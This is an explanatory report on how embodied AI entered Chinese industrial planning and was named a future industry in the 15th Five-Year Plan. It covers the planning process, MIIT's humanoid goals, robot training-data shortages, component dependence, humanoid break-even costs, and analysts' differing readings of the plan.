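# Embodied AI as a future industry in China's 15th Five-Year Plan

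## How embodied AI entered Chinese planning before October 2025

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine, usually a robot. The Chinese term is 具身智能, which official translators render as "embodied AI" or "embodied intelligence". In October 2025, the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party named it as one of six future industries for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. By then, Chinese ministries had been writing robot policy for years, first for industrial robots and then for humanoids, but the term did not appear in the government's main annual policy speech until March 2025.

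### What counts as embodied AI

Shanghai TARS Robotics demonstrated assembly-line tasks, including cable routing, on a replica production line at a Shanghai trade fair in July 2026, Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reported. Routing a cable is awkward because it bends and rarely lies in the same position twice.

A chatbot can write instructions for a worker handling a cable, but it cannot touch the cable itself. A conventional industrial robot can move the cable along a programmed path thousands of times with great precision, as long as a fixture holds it in the same place at the start. If the cable slips a few centimetres, the gripper misses it. An embodied AI system uses camera images and touch readings to estimate where the cable is, chooses and makes a movement, then checks the result before moving again. Zhao Xiaoguang, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, made this distinction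 for the news site Huanqiu, contrasting embodied AI with "disembodied" intelligence, which only computes.

A robot is humanoid because of its body shape, whether it runs embodied AI or a fixed script. Embodied AI can also run on other robots, such as an arm on a workbench. Many of the humanoids that dance or kickbox in company videos follow a fixed script or a remote operator, according to *Embodied AI*, a report from MERICS, a German research institute that studies China. The report also lists cable assembly among the tasks that Chinese humanoids still do badly.

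### How a five-year plan is made

China has had five-year plans since 1953. The early ones followed the Soviet model and set detailed quantitative targets, especially for heavy industry. *Plenums and Plans in China* (Harris, 2026) traces the later move towards looser guidance. In 2006, the word for "plan" in the name changed from *jihua* to *guihua*, which has a broader sense of strategic direction, to mark this shift. The 15th Plan came about in four steps.

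1. The Party set the direction. The Central Committee, a body of about two hundred senior members, passed a resolution on economic priorities in July 2024. From January 2025 a working group under Xi Jinping sent research teams to the provinces, gathered comments from the public and circulated a draft among senior officials. The Central Committee issued the resulting Recommendations (建议) in October 2025.
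2. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, worked with other ministries to turn the Recommendations into a much longer draft, the Outline (纲要). The Party leadership and the State Council, China's cabinet, then considered the draft.
3. The National People's Congress, the legislature, approved the Outline on 12 March 2026.
4. Ministries, provinces and cities write plans of their own to carry the Outline out. Each province sends its draft to the NDRC for alignment before the provincial congress votes on it.

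For decades this sequence rested largely on custom and, from 2018, on a joint opinion of the Party and the State Council. On the same day as it approved the Outline, the legislature passed a law that NPC Observer's *NPC 2026* (2026) describes as the first statute on the whole procedure. *Law on National Development Plans* (Wei, 2026) presents the law's articles alongside the earlier drafts. The articles show what force each layer has.

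The Recommendations place no direct legal duty on companies or provinces. They carry weight because Article 7 requires the State Council to base the Outline on them. The Outline constrains officials far more than firms. Ministries and local governments must keep their policies in line with its industrial directions (Article 26), and central government money goes first to its major tasks and projects, subject to the ordinary budget rules (Article 27). How well an authority carries out the plan is also an "important reference" in judging its performance (Article 34). Changing the Outline midway requires the Party leadership's consent and a vote of the legislature's standing committee.

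Some commitments in the Outline are firmer than others. Harris counts twenty headline targets in both the 14th and the 15th Plans, eight "binding" and twelve "expected". An industry named without a numerical target falls into neither group. Officials still have reason to promote it, but they cannot be held to a specific figure.

Numerical targets tend to appear in plans from lower levels of government. In April 2025 the manufacturing city of Dongguan published an action plan for intelligent robots, its Bureau of Industry and Information Technology's *东莞市加快智能机器人产业创新发展行动计划（2025-2027 年）* (2025). By 2027, the city wanted more than 1,000 companies in its robot cluster, with combined revenue above 100 billion yuan, and at least 50 model scenarios, meaning specific workplaces and tasks in which to use the robots.

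It is debatable whether the central government can keep such plans consistent. Zhou Guangquan, a senior legislator cited in *Two Sessions*, an analysis of the new law, expects the law to curb arbitrary local deviation by placing local and sector plans strictly below the national one. But Article 36 also calls on local governments to bring out local strengths, and a city that wants a robot industry can easily present one as a local strength.

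### Emerging industries and future industries

Chinese planners sort new industries into two groups. Strategic emerging industries already have working products and paying customers, and policy aims to scale them up. Wan Jinbo, also of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, described future industries to Huanqiu as only budding or starting to commercialise, but likely to become very important to the economy later. Their methods, uses and business models remain unsettled.

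The government sets different policies for the two groups. In its March 2025 government work report, the State Council promised demonstration projects for "large-scale application" in emerging industries such as commercial space flight, and a mechanism to increase funding for future industries. Zhang Yunming, a vice-minister at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which runs most robot policy, made a similar distinction in January 2026. At a press conference covered in CENA's *2025年工业和信息化发展成效显著* (2026), he spoke of expanding emerging industries and positioning China early in future ones.

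The boundary between emerging and future industries is blurry for robots. The 15th Five-Year Plan lists robotics as an emerging industry and embodied AI as a future one, so two robot arms from the same production line could fall into different categories because of their software.

### Robot policy from 2021 to 2023

The 14th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature adopted in March 2021, named six fields for future industries: brain-inspired intelligence, quantum information, gene technology, future networks, deep-sea and aerospace development, and hydrogen energy and energy storage. Robots instead came under manufacturing, where the planners wanted better controllers, motor drives and reducers (the gearboxes in a robot's joints).

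Two robot policies followed, which Ellen Rumley and Allison Okamura describe as a pair in Robohub's *Robotics roadmaps from around the world spotlight of the month* (2026). MIIT's 2021 plan for the robotics industry supported research to replace foreign components, while the 2023 "Robot+" action plan aimed to raise demand by promoting the use of robots in ten sectors, including farming, logistics and health. MERICS reports that Chinese companies supplied over 57 percent of the domestic industrial robot market in 2024, overtaking foreign suppliers for the first time. Most of those robots were fixed machines that each did a single job.

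Chinese planning turned towards learning machines when it took up humanoid robots. MIIT released its guiding opinions on humanoid robots on 2 November 2023, according to Global Times' *China issues guidance on humanoid robot development* (2023). In the Chinese text, *人形机器人创新发展指导意见* (gov.cn), the ministry predicted that humanoids would become the next disruptive product after computers, smartphones and new-energy vehicles, and called them a "new track" for future industries.

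MIIT divided the technical work by analogy with the human body. The "large brain" is software built on large AI models that perceives the surroundings, interprets the task and decides what to do. The "small brain" (小脑, the Chinese word for the cerebellum) controls movement, keeping the robot balanced on rough ground and coordinating its limbs. The "limbs" category covers arms, dexterous hands and legs, along with a light, strong frame and a longer-lasting power supply. The ministry wanted the robots to be used first in dangerous settings such as rescue work, in electronics and car factories, and in services such as health care and housework.

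The guidance describes embodied AI but never uses the phrase 具身智能, and MIIT limited the policy to robots with a particular body shape. Two weeks earlier, Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市促进智能机器人产业高质量创新发展行动方案（2023-2025 年）* (2023) had used a broader category, defining an intelligent robot by its ability to perceive, decide and work with some autonomy in unstructured or changing surroundings.

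### Which of the 2025 goals China met

MIIT set goals for 2025 and 2027 in the humanoid guidance but did not specify a production volume or budget. It also did not say how to measure phrases such as "international advanced level", so deciding whether the goals were met involves some judgement. The table compares the main 2025 goals with the evidence in the MERICS report.

| MIIT's goal for 2025 | Position around the end of 2025 | Met? |
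|---|---|---|
| Batch production of complete robots | About 12,800 humanoids built in the year, some 90 percent of the world total | Yes |
| Demonstration use in hazardous work, manufacturing and services | Trials in car and appliance factories, mostly small and limited to simple tasks | In manufacturing, at trial scale |
| Two or three companies with global influence, and two or three industrial clusters | Unitree, UBTech and AgiBot among the leading makers; activity concentrated around cities such as Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen | Probably |
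| Breakthroughs in "large brain", "small brain" and limbs | Progress on models for narrow tasks; no general-purpose foundation model; weak fine manipulation | In part |
| Products at an international advanced level | Cheaper than Western rivals; about half as efficient as human workers, by the UBTech founder's estimate | Unclear |
| Secure supply of core components | German and Japanese firms supply 90 percent of the special ball screws for precise positioning; most major developers use Nvidia products | No |

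China met the goals that depended on manufacturing capacity but fell short on those that depended on software and precision parts. Demand is harder to judge from these goals, because factories can produce robots that never do useful work. Zhou Aimin, a dean at East China Normal University, told Xinhua in July 2026 that most humanoids were still confined to research displays and theme-park performances.

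MIIT's more demanding goals for 2027 are a secure and reliable supply chain, overall strength at the world's advanced level, and humanoids "deeply integrated" into the real economy. The missed component goal directly affects the supply chain goal.

### From humanoids to embodied AI

In January 2024 MIIT and six other bodies, including the science and education ministries and the agency that oversees centrally owned state companies, issued joint opinions on future industries. The opinions replaced the 14th Plan's short list with six broad directions: manufacturing, information, energy, materials, space and health. They also named humanoid robots as one of the landmark products to develop, whereas robots had not been among the future industries in 2021. The goals for 2025, such as a hundred core technologies and a hundred leading companies, covered all future industries together, so they can't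 be used to measure progress in robots.

The term "embodied AI" first appeared in a government work report on 5 March 2025, when Premier Li Qiang presented that year's report to the legislature. According to a summary on gov.cn, the government's website, the country would increase funding for future industries and foster fields such as "biomanufacturing, quantum technology, embodied artificial intelligence, and 6G technology". A work report sets tasks for a single year, and the passage gave no amount for the funding mechanism. But the change of term widened the policy beyond humanoids to include other machines, such as a wheeled robot with two arms or a single arm that learns to route cables.

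Li mentioned robots again in the same report, under "AI Plus", a programme to spread AI through the economy that had first appeared in the 2024 work report. He listed intelligent robots, connected cars and AI-enabled phones as "intelligent terminals", the devices through which people and businesses would use AI.

The State Council expanded that programme in August 2025 with opinions addressed to all provinces and ministries. SESEC, a European standardisation project in China, dates their approval to 31 July and their issue to 21 August; they became public on 26 August. The Chinese text, *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), sets a target of more than 70 percent adoption of new-generation intelligent terminals and AI agents (software that carries out tasks on its own) by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. By 2035, China is to have entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent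 society".

China could meet these targets without widespread use of robots. Huanqiu's *重大部署!中国“人工智能+”行动“路线图”来了* lists robots in the same category as cars, phones, computers, smart-home equipment and wearables, so China could reach 90 percent on phones and software alone. The target sentence also does not specify whether the percentages refer to people, companies or devices. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translates the measure as a "penetration rate", while the newsletter Geopolitechs takes it to mean that AI products will be daily necessities for over 70 percent of people in China.

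Local governments competed over the target despite its loose definition. In its December 2025 plan, *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案*, Chongqing, a municipality of provincial rank, moved the 70 percent target forward to 2026 and set itself a target of more than 80 percent for 2027.

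## October 2025: what the Party's recommendations say

The Central Committee held its fourth plenum, a full meeting of its members, in Beijing from 20 to 23 October 2025 and adopted the Recommendations on the last day. The Party released a communiqué with the broad aims that same day, according to CGTN's *China unveils development blueprint for the next five years*. At a press conference on 24 October, Zheng Shanjie, who heads the NDRC, named the six future industries. The full text of the Recommendations came out on 28 October, along with the speech in which Xi Jinping had explained the draft to the plenum.

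The Recommendations have 61 numbered items, on subjects from grain to national defence. Embodied AI appears in only one of them, item 8, which covers emerging and future industries.

### The wording of item 8

Item 8 begins with emerging industries such as new energy and aerospace, which the Central Committee wants to scale up quickly through large demonstrations of new products. The paragraph on future industries is more tentative. In the official English version, the CPC Central Committee's *Recommendations of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2025), the leadership calls for "forward-looking plans" and names six possible "new drivers of economic growth":

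- quantum technology
- biomanufacturing, which uses living cells or enzymes to make materials, fuels and medicines
- hydrogen and nuclear fusion power
- brain-computer interfaces, which let a person control a device through brain signals
- embodied AI
- 6G mobile communications

The list puts hydrogen and fusion in one entry, though they are different technologies, and Xinhua's *New growth drivers in sight as China powers up future industries* (2026) counts six sectors.

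The Chinese list ends with 等, roughly "and so on", which the translators translated as "such as". The six technologies are therefore examples, and a ministry or province can treat another technology as a future industry without departing from the text. The Chinese sentence has no grammatical subject, which is normal in Party documents, and the translators added "we". Neither version assigns the work to a particular ministry.

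The Central Committee wants planners to explore four things in these industries. "Diverse technology roadmaps" means trying several technical approaches instead of choosing one early. Some robot developers, for example, train a model to turn camera images and verbal instructions directly into movements, while others work on "world models", which predict how the surroundings will change. The NDRC encouraged work on both in August 2026, according to Global Times' *China requires robotics industry development to suit local conditions* (2026). "Typical application scenarios" are tasks common to many workplaces, such as sorting goods in a warehouse. A "feasible business model" might be to sell a robot, rent it out or charge for each completed task. "Market regulation rules" could cover the safety tests a robot must pass before it works near people, or who pays if it injures someone.

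The Central Committee also proposes using venture capital, new methods of regulation, and mechanisms to increase funding and share risks. Venture capital investors buy stakes in young companies, expecting a few successes to make up for many failures. Risk sharing would shift some of the losses away from a failed company and its backers, for instance through a state guarantee or insurance, but the Central Committee did not specify a form. The government had already promised a funding mechanism in its March 2025 work report, so the new element is risk sharing. The item ends with support for specialised small companies and for "unicorns", private start-ups worth more than a billion dollars.

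The passage contains no budget, numerical target, deadline or responsible agency, and the Recommendations do not mention humanoids or any other robots. The lack of detail is partly due to the type of document. In *Explanation of the Recommendations of the Central Committee of the Communist Party*, Xi (2025) told the plenum that the objectives are "primarily qualitative" and that the drafters of the later plan would settle the necessary numbers. But the Central Committee did include some firm figures and dates on other subjects, such as another 50 million tonnes of grain production capacity and a peak in carbon emissions before 2030.

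### What changed from the 2021 list

The 14th Five-Year Plan also had six entries for future industries. The table pairs each with its nearest equivalent in the Recommendations.

| 14th Plan, March 2021 | Recommendations, October 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum information | Quantum technology | Broader name |
| Gene technology | Biomanufacturing | More emphasis on production |
| Future networks | 6G mobile communications | A specific generation of network |
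| Hydrogen energy and energy storage | Hydrogen and nuclear fusion power | Fusion in, storage out |
| Brain-inspired intelligence | Brain-computer interfaces | From computing modelled on the brain to devices connected to it |
| Deep-sea and aerospace development | None | Aerospace appears only among the emerging industries |
| None | Embodied AI | New |

Embodied AI is the only entry in the 2025 list with no predecessor in the earlier list. Energy storage is no longer on the list, but the Central Committee calls for new types of storage elsewhere in the document, in its item on the energy system.

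### Embodied AI in the rest of the document

The main passage on AI is in item 14, on digital technology, and does not mention embodied AI. In it, the Central Committee calls for a better supply of computing power, algorithms and data, and for extending AI Plus to industry, culture, public services and government. Robot makers could benefit from these measures, as could any other AI company.

In item 11, the Central Committee promises "unconventional measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in fields such as integrated circuits, industrial machine tools, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. Biomanufacturing is the only one of the six future industries named there, which suggests that embodied AI has a lower priority. Robots need chips, software and advanced materials, so the measures could indirectly ease some of their component problems. Item 12 adds general support,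 including more sites for pilot-scale testing, larger tax deductions for research and more government purchasing of innovative domestic products.

Xi did not mention embodied AI in his speech to the plenum. He discussed "new quality productive forces", the Party's term for growth that comes from innovation. He said their development depends on a place's resources and that officials should "refrain from rushing headlong into new initiatives".

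### Zheng Shanjie's ten-year estimate

At the press conference on 24 October, Zheng estimated that the new industries' growth over the next decade would be equivalent to "creating a whole new high-tech sector in China", in the words of Xinhua's *Key recommendations document outlines priorities in China's next five-year blueprint* (2025).

The comparison includes no sum in yuan or base year, and it is unclear whether "scale" refers to sales, value added or something else. The ten years run to about 2035, well past the end of the plan. News reports differ on which industries Zheng meant. CGTN applies the estimate to the six future industries, while The Standard's *China to foster future industries create another hi tech industry base* applies it to emerging and future industries together, a much larger group. Ren and Zhang (2025), in *Govt expects over $1t of market space addition in five years*,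 translate the same remark as a prediction that the industries will "reshape" the high-tech sector rather than an estimate of size.

China's industrial value added was 41.7 trillion yuan in 2025, the industry minister told Xinmin Weekly (2026) and other media, and high-tech manufacturing made up 17.1 percent of the value added by larger firms. Applying that percentage to the total gives a rough estimate of 7 trillion yuan. This overstates the larger firms' high-tech output, because the total includes small firms. If Zheng meant high-tech manufacturing, the new industries would together have to add several trillion yuan of value a year.

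Embodied AI would probably be a small part of that. The State Council's Development Research Center expects China's embodied AI market to reach 400 billion yuan in 2030 and exceed 1 trillion in 2035, according to Xinhua's *China to promote sound, orderly development of embodied intelligence industry* (2025). Value added would be lower than these market-size figures because it excludes the cost of bought-in parts and materials.

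At the same press conference, Zheng gave two larger figures that are easy to misapply to robots. He cited 10 trillion yuan of new "market space" over five years from upgrading traditional industries, and markets worth a trillion yuan or more in strategic emerging industries.

### The NDRC's warning in November

On 27 November, five weeks after the plenum, a reporter asked the NDRC about a possible bubble in embodied AI. Spokeswoman Li Chao replied that frontier industries, including embodied AI, always have to balance "speed" and "bubbles". According to Huanqiu, she said China had more than 150 humanoid robot companies, that the number was rising, and that over half were start-ups or entrants from other industries. Li called this good for innovation but warned against a rush of near-identical products that would squeeze research and development. Companies selling similar machines have to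 compete on price, which leaves them less money for difficult work on software and robot hands.

Some coverage made stronger claims than she did. Fortune's *China warns of bubble risks in booming humanoid robots arena* (2025), a Bloomberg report, describes "remarkably similar robots from more than 150 companies". Li had counted 150 companies and spoken of similar products as a risk, but she did not say that all 150 were making the same thing or that a bubble had already formed. Zhang and Woo's Reuters report kept closer to her wording. Shares in the humanoid maker UBTech rose more than 4 percent the next day. Investors thought it might gain from consolidation, according to the longer Chinese version of the Bloomberg report in Fortune China. That version also describes how earlier investment booms in bike-sharing and semiconductors drove many small firms out of business.

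Li also said that the industry was growing by more than 50 percent a year. She cited market researchers' forecasts for 2030, which China Daily translates as "over 100 billion yuan", a quarter of the Development Research Center's figure for the same year. The Chinese phrase, 千亿元, can loosely mean any sum in the hundreds of billions, so the forecasts may not conflict, but they are too imprecise to be of much use to a company deciding whether to build a factory.

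The NDRC planned three sets of measures, which Li linked to the specialised plans then being prepared under the 15th Five-Year Plan. MLex (2025) summarises them in English.

1. **Standards and market rules.** The NDRC would speed up industry standards and evaluation systems, which could help buyers tell similar-looking robots apart. It would also set up mechanisms for companies to enter and leave the industry. Li gave no criteria for either.
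2. **Core technology.** Companies, universities and research institutes would get support to make large-brain and small-brain models work together. They would also work on dividing computation between remote data centres and the robot's own chips, since a robot that is losing its balance cannot wait for a distant server. Another task was to combine simulated training data with data from real robots. Simulation is cheap, but simulated objects do not slip and bend exactly as real ones do.
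3. **Shared facilities.** The NDRC would promote sites for training robots and for pilot-scale testing, the stage between a prototype and mass production. Sharing these sites nationwide would spare small companies the cost of building their own.

Li's warning is consistent with the October listing. She identified humanoid robots' technical routes, business models and application scenarios as immature, and the Central Committee had told planners to explore the same three things, in almost the same Chinese words. Her standards and entry rules correspond to the remaining item, market regulation. Elsewhere in the Recommendations, the Central Committee had also called for action against "rat race competition" and for tighter rules on how local governments promote their economies.

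The two policies are still in tension, because a national listing gives local officials and investors a reason to back robot companies, including those with nothing new to offer. The listing was only five weeks old when Li described the crowding, so it can hardly have been the cause. Bloomberg traces the boom to early 2025, when Unitree's robots danced on the televised Spring Festival gala, but the listing could prolong it. Using strict entry rules to curb the crowding could also shut out an unusual newcomer along with the imitators, and exploring diverse technical routes takes many companies trying different things. How much that matters depends on how many of the 150 companies are doing original work, which Li did not estimate.

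The NDRC was still worried about crowding nine months later. At a press conference on 28 August 2026, Li warned against blindly following the trend and urged local governments to build on their own resources and industrial strengths, according to the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai. She also announced further support for training grounds and test sites.

### The National Venture Capital Guidance Fund

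The government had begun to prepare a large source of venture capital before the plenum. During the legislature's annual session in March 2025, Zheng announced a National Venture Capital Guidance Fund (国家创业投资引导基金). A guidance fund places public money in investment funds to attract other investors. Zheng expected this one to draw in nearly 1 trillion yuan from local governments and the private sector. Its term is 20 years, about twice that of an ordinary venture fund, which gives young companies more time to become profitable.

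Zheng named AI, quantum technology, and hydrogen energy and storage among the fund's priorities but did not announce a separate share for robotics. The trillion yuan is a hoped-for total across many technologies, and the central government is relying on other investors to provide it. It cannot be counted as money committed to embodied AI.

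## March 2026: the adopted plan and how analysts read it

The Outline largely kept the October passage on future industries, including its six technologies and four things to explore. It added institutions to support future industries in general and, in a text box, one sentence of technical tasks for embodied AI. Analysts disagree about how much that sentence matters.

### What the Outline added

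The *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, translated into English by EUCLERA, a project on Chinese legal reform, has 62 chapters. Chapter 5, on new industries, lists robotics as an emerging industry and embodied AI as a future industry.

The planners can change the list of future industries through "dynamic adjustment". Embodied AI could move up to the emerging industries before 2030 or drop off the list, but the chapter gives no criteria for either. The government also plans national research institutes for future industries and "concept validation centers", which typically check whether a laboratory result could work as a product before anyone pays to develop it. Pioneer zones will go to regions with strong universities and a strong industrial base, so the central government has grounds to turn down cities that have neither. This may ease the crowding that the NDRC warned about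 in November.

The chapter also mentions regulatory sandboxes, in which a regulator lets companies try a new product under supervision before the ordinary rules are settled. A sandbox could suit delivery robots that share pavements with pedestrians. The planners promise legislation for biopharmaceuticals, intelligent driving and the low-altitude economy (drones and small aircraft), but do not include embodied AI in that list.

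None of the 20 headline indicators in Box 1 concerns robots. The closest is core digital industries' share of GDP, which should rise from 10.5 to 12.5 percent by 2030. China could reach that target with software and telecoms alone.

Embodied AI is the second of ten items in Box 3, whose title refers to new industries and "new tracks". Integrated circuits come first, and the box also includes biomanufacturing, green hydrogen and brain-computer interfaces. Quantum technology and fusion are in a different box, on frontier science, and 6G is in one on infrastructure. The drafters evidently see embodied AI as something to manufacture and sell within about five years, and fusion as a research problem. But no item in Box 3 has a numerical target. Other boxes have them, including 500,000 new base stations for advanced 5G and about 110 gigawatts of nuclear capacity, so the drafters could have set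 one for robots.

The Box 3 entry has five main tasks: coordinate training grounds, combine virtual and physical training, develop models that join the large brain to the small brain, solve problems in robot bodies and core components, and speed up the upgrading and commercialization of humanoids and other robots. It also calls for research into "physical AI", a loose term that overlaps heavily with embodied AI. The tasks correspond fairly closely to the problems researchers report. *具身智能的关键挑战和技术*, a review of the field by Hao, Tang and Zheng (2026) of Tianjin University, names three difficulties: collecting good data, building embodied models, and making training and decision-making efficient.

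### Training grounds and the shortage of robot data

A company training a chatbot can start with internet text, estimated in one forecast at about 300 trillion tokens (word fragments), but robot developers have no equivalent stock of data on how hard to grip a cup or the force on a joint when a screw jams. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, describes this gap in *具身智能训练场研究报告* (2026), a report on training grounds written with a Shanghai humanoid company and a testing laboratory.

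CAICT cites an outside estimate of how much data robotics would need for a breakthrough like ChatGPT's. A model with 55 billion parameters would need about 1.1 trillion tokens. A robot that records eight steps a second, at three tokens each, and does two hours of useful work a day for 300 days would produce about 52 million tokens a year, so supplying the data would take some 21,200 robots a full year. That is well above China's total humanoid output in 2025. The robots would log almost 13 million hours, while the world's stock of high-quality real data is between a few hundred thousand and a million hours. The estimate uses the ratio of data to model size from language models, and nobody knows whether that ratio holds for robots.

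There is some evidence that more data helps. The American company Generalist AI trained its GEN-1 model on more than 500,000 hours of real-world data and reported an average success rate of 99 percent on tasks such as folding T-shirts and packing phones.

At a training ground, an operator typically wears a virtual-reality headset or moves a pair of control arms, and the robot copies the movements as it wipes a table or sorts parts. Cameras and sensors on the robot record what it sees, how its joints move and what it touches. Staff synchronise the recordings, label each step and remove private information. They used to throw away failed attempts, but some now keep them because a robot also has to learn to recover from mistakes. Engineers then train a model, try it on a robot in the same mock-up and collect more data on whatever goes wrong.

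An hour of usable data from a remotely operated robot costs about 275 yuan at a large site and can cost thousands at a small one. Even at the lower price, 13 million hours would cost about 3.5 billion yuan. Filming people with head-mounted cameras is much cheaper, but engineers must then translate the movements of a human hand into those of a particular gripper.

By the end of June 2026, more than 70 training grounds were operating in China and another 46 were under construction or planned, by CAICT's incomplete count. The institute complains that many of them copy each other's scenarios, produce less than their nominal capacity, share little data and have no lasting business model. The word "coordinated" in Box 3 is important because 70 sites add much less useful training data if they all record the same parts-sorting task than if they record different tasks. MERICS adds that datasets are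 hard to share because companies have not standardised their hardware or software.

Combining virtual and physical training is meant to get more out of each hour of training on real robots. A simulated robot can attempt a grasp millions of times without breaking anything. Engineers then transfer the skill to a real robot, see where it fails, and use those failures to correct the model or the simulation. Among Chinese companies, AgiBot builds its own sites to collect real data, while Galbot prefers synthetic data and has built a large simulated dataset of hand grasps, according to MERICS. In one test that CAICT describes, AgiBot and a Shanghai research institute kept updating a model with results from robots at work, and it scored almost 50 percent higher on long tasks than with ordinary training on examples.

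### Joining the large brain to the small brain

In the layered design, the large brain plans the task and passes a series of smaller goals to the small brain, which controls the robot's movements. Officials in Beijing described the small brain as a library of skills in the drafting note for the city's 2025–2027 plan. The design is weakest at the handover between the two. Without information about what the arm can reach, the large brain may set a goal the small brain cannot carry out. If the small brain only receives goals, it also cannot send back information about why a movement failed, such as why a cup slipped.

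Vision-language-action models turn images and instructions directly into movements, which removes much of the handover. In *具身智能机器人技术演进与未来展望*, Xu Jun and colleagues at Xi'an Jiaotong University treat this end-to-end approach, the layered approach and world models as the three main routes. The "integrated" models in Box 3 could be a single network or two networks trained together, so the wording does not commit the state to one route.

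MERICS judges that China is behind in vision-language-action models. Google DeepMind originated them with RT-2, while Chinese models remained narrow. Galbot, for example, uses separate models for grasping, navigation and shop work. AgiBot announced GO-1 in 2025 as its first general model, but MERICS does not consider it a full vision-language-action model.

That judgement may already need revising. CAICT describes RDT2, a Tsinghua University model trained on more than 10,000 hours of household data that people recorded with hand-held grippers. It ran on different robots without further training and did better than π0.5, a well-known American model, at folding clothes, clearing a table and closing a zip. Transferring between robot bodies is one thing a general model must do, though success at a few household tasks does not make a robot general-purpose.

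The reliance on Nvidia is harder to fix through research. Nvidia sells the Jetson computers that many robots carry and supplies the Isaac software that companies use to simulate and train them. Unitree, UBTech, Galbot, EngineAI and AgiBot were among the first to receive its latest module, Jetson Thor. MERICS notes that US export controls have focused on data-centre chips and largely spared these smaller modules, but that this could change as the modules become more powerful. The Box 3 entry does not mention robot chips. The Outline's measures on domestic AI chips appear elsewhere and cover the whole AI industry.

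### Bodies and core components

A ball screw turns a motor's rotation into straight-line movement, with small balls rolling in the thread to reduce friction. In a robot's leg or arm, it has to be precise, strong and small. The German and Japanese companies that hold the 90 percent share reported by MERICS are Schaeffler, THK and NSK. Box 2 of the plan, on industrial foundations, lists high-precision ball screws together with bearings, gears and motors. Much of the state's effort on robot parts may therefore come under general manufacturing policy, which also serves other industries that buy these parts.

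Some Chinese officials and industry figures describe the position more favourably. In August 2025 China Electronics News (2025) quoted Xu Xiaolan, speaking about ten years of the World Robot Conference, as saying that humanoids now used Chinese-made motors and planetary roller screws, a related part with threaded rollers instead of balls. Both accounts can be true, because a Chinese company may sell a working screw while most robot makers still buy German or Japanese ones. The 90 percent figure is not especially solid, since MERICS took it from a fund manager's August 2025 article.

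China is strong in most other parts. MERICS cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that 63 percent of the key companies in the humanoid supply chain are Chinese, and carmakers such as XPeng and GAC reuse sensors or batteries from electric vehicles in their robots. But robots made from good parts can still have assembly faults, and a factory building ten thousand robots cannot correct these by hand the way a laboratory building ten can. Chen Jianyu, who founded a Beijing robot company, told Wang and Zhang (2026) that workers had once spread glue unevenly while assembling motors, and some of the finished robots moved abnormally. His company had to add several quality checks to solve the problem.

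### What a humanoid would have to cost

In April 2026, MERICS reported that Chinese industrial humanoids cost 300,000 to 500,000 yuan on average. The brokerage Guotai Securities put the break-even price at 160,000 yuan, based on an annual labour cost of 80,000 yuan and a two-year payback period.

The calculation assumes that one robot fully replaces one worker. It leaves out electricity, repairs, software fees, interest, and the engineer who sets the robot up. Each 10,000 yuan of such costs per year would lower the break-even price by 20,000 yuan. MERICS does not give the working hours behind the figure, so the first row of the table assumes that the robot works the same single shift as the worker. The other rows change the robot's hours or its productivity. The productivity change uses the estimate by UBTech's founder that humanoids are half as efficient as people, taken here to mean half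 the output per hour.

| Robot's output and hours | Labour cost saved per year (yuan) | Break-even price (yuan) | Years to recover 300,000–500,000 yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same output as a worker, one shift | 80,000 | 160,000 | 3.8–6.3 |
| Half the output, one shift | 40,000 | 80,000 | 7.5–12.5 |
| Half the output, two shifts | 80,000 | 160,000 | 3.8–6.3 |
| Half the output, three shifts | 120,000 | 240,000 | 2.5–4.2 |
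| Same output as a worker, three shifts | 240,000 | 480,000 | 1.3–2.1 |

A humanoid with half a worker's output on a single shift would pay for itself only if prices fell by 73 to 84 percent. Running it for three shifts raises its value to 240,000 yuan, which is still less than the lowest price in the range. A robot that was as productive as a person and worked three shifts would already pay for itself at most current prices. The three-shift estimates are optimistic because they assume that the factory has work for every shift and that charging and repairs take no time.

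Productivity and hours therefore matter at least as much as price. Unitree sells its G1 humanoid for about €11,650, or roughly 95,000 yuan, which is well under Guotai's threshold, but the robot saves no wages if it cannot do the job. Better models, and the data to train them, could improve the commercial case more than cheaper motors would.

### Three readings of the plan

*China Just Made Physical AI the Center of Its Economy*, an essay in the newsletter Six Degrees of Robotics, makes the boldest case for the importance of Box 3. It argues that the embodied AI entry may matter more than any economic figure in the plan, and it calls the entry's wording "the language of procurement". Its reasoning is that data is the main bottleneck in robotics and that useful data comes from robots at work. China has about two million industrial robots and is now building shared sites to train new ones, so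 the essay predicts that Chinese companies will improve each generation of models faster than rivals who have to negotiate for data one customer at a time.

The essay is right about the bottleneck, and right that the drafters spread embodied AI across several chapters, including the one on AI models, where it appears just before a call to explore routes to general AI. But procurement needs a buyer, a quantity and a budget, and Box 3 has none of these. Six Degrees also refers to a "defined timeline" for ending dependence on foreign parts, though the entry contains no dates. It lists national security as the sixth field of the AI Plus programme, where the Outline has global cooperation.

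The two million industrial robots are also a weaker advantage than they seem. CAICT says nobody had systematically recorded the mix of vision, force and movement data that embodied models need. Data from a welding arm that has made the same weld a million times is of little use for training a robot to fold a shirt. The case for a national data advantage depends on the new training grounds sharing the data they collect, and so far they share little.

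The International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) is much less optimistic about humanoids. The federation, a trade body, agrees that China is moving towards robots with more AI but expects conventional machines to remain central to fast, precise production. An industrial arm has only the joints its task requires, so it is simpler to control, faster and more reliable than a humanoid. The federation sees more promise for humanoids in services, where mobility and a human-like manner matter more. It does not expect mass adoption in factories or homes in the near or medium term.

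The federation also says that the plan foresees the commercialization of humanoids "rather towards the end" of the period. Neither Chapter 5 nor Box 3 gives such a date, and the drafters wrote only that commercialization should accelerate. A late date is plausible given the cost figures, but it seems to be the federation's own forecast.

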